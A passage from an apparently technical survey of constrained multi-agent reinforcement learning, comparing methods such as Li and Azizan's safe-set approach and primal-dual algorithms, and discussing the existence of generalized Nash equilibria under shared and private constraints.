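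The game avoids the difficulty with product policies. Each player's state depends only on its own actions, so each player has a fixed convex set of occupancy measures. Because the budget limits the sum of the two players' use, the allowed pairs (q₁, q₂) also form a convex set. A limit on collisions would generally not give a convex set, because it would depend on products of the two players' probabilities.

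The players do not know the transition probabilities, and the reward can change arbitrarily between episodes. Resource use, however, can vary only randomly around fixed averages, because earlier work showed that no algorithm can control both regret and constraint violation if the constraints also change arbitrarily.

After T episodes, both the regret and the total constraint violation are of order √T. The average violation over 10,000 episodes is thus about 0.01, ignoring constants. As with PDPG-0, slack in one episode can offset a violation in another. The regret compares each player's choices with equilibrium play over the whole run, so low regret does not guarantee that the last pair of policies is close to an equilibrium.

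### Safety at every state

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Li and Azizan, 2024) requires a shared condition h(s) ≥ 0 at every state the agents visit. The agents have a common objective and do not compete, but the condition still limits what each agent can do given the others' actions. In terms of occupancy measures, unsafe states must have zero occupancy. This constraint is linear, but no policy can satisfy it strictly, so Slater's condition fails.

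Li and Azizan's method has no multipliers. Each agent learns a safety policy and a task policy, which is why they call the method "dual". The safety policies identify the states from which the team can stay safe forever. Within this set, each agent in turn picks the most rewarding action that keeps the team inside it, given the others' latest choices. With ten agents and five actions each, the agents compare 50 actions per state instead of almost ten million joint actions. For finite problems with deterministic transitions, Li and Azizan prove that the method converges to a generalised Nash equilibrium.

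Updating one agent at a time can also make the safe set too small. Suppose two robots carry a load and can stop in time only if both brake. If neither robot's initial safety policy brakes, changing just one policy won't stop them in time, so the algorithm treats the state as unsafe. Li and Azizan acknowledge that the safe set depends on the initial policies and the order of updates, and may not be the largest possible.

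| Method | Agents' goals | Constraints | Linear in occupancy? | Primal-dual? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues | Common | Private | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Alatur and colleagues | Individual, with a potential | Shared | Yes | No, because of the duality gap |
| Ding and colleagues | Opposed | Shared budget | Yes | Yes |
| Li and Azizan | Common | Shared, at every state | Yes, without slack | No, it restricts actions instead |

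### Nonlinear utilities, constraints and competition together

Three searches of arXiv in October 2026 found no learning method for Markov games that combines nonlinear utilities, explicit constraints and competing agents, though a wider search might find one. The closest paper was *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints*. It proves that equilibria exist when the utilities and shared constraints are concave in each player's own choice, even if the set of allowed joint choices is not convex. It also gives an algorithm that converges to an equilibrium.

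This result could help if each agent's transitions are independent of the other agents, as in the game of Ding and colleagues. Each agent then chooses an occupancy measure from a fixed polytope, and a shared constraint could be an entropy floor on the average of their state distributions. That constraint is jointly concave, so Rosen's theorem already guarantees an equilibrium. But if agents influence each other's transitions, the set of occupancy measures each can achieve depends on the other agents' policies, and neither result applies directly.

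A penalty extends the existence theorem of Gemp and colleagues to private constraints. The extension assumes that each agent's constraint function gᵢ is continuous and concave in its own occupancy measure, and that agent i can achieve a slack of at least ξ whatever the others do. Subtracting z·max{0, −gᵢ} from agent i's utility keeps that utility concave, so the penalised game has a Nash equilibrium. By the single-agent bound, the multiplier is at most R/ξ, where R is the difference between the agent's highest and lowest utility. If z is larger than this, no agent gains by breaking its constraint, so the equilibrium is also a generalised Nash equilibrium of the constrained game.

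This argument shows only that an equilibrium exists, and its slack condition can easily fail. The two transmitters from the networked problem violate it because either can block the other by always transmitting. Unlike a teammate, a competitor has no reason to respond to the other agent's multiplier unless a shared constraint or a penalty gives it one.
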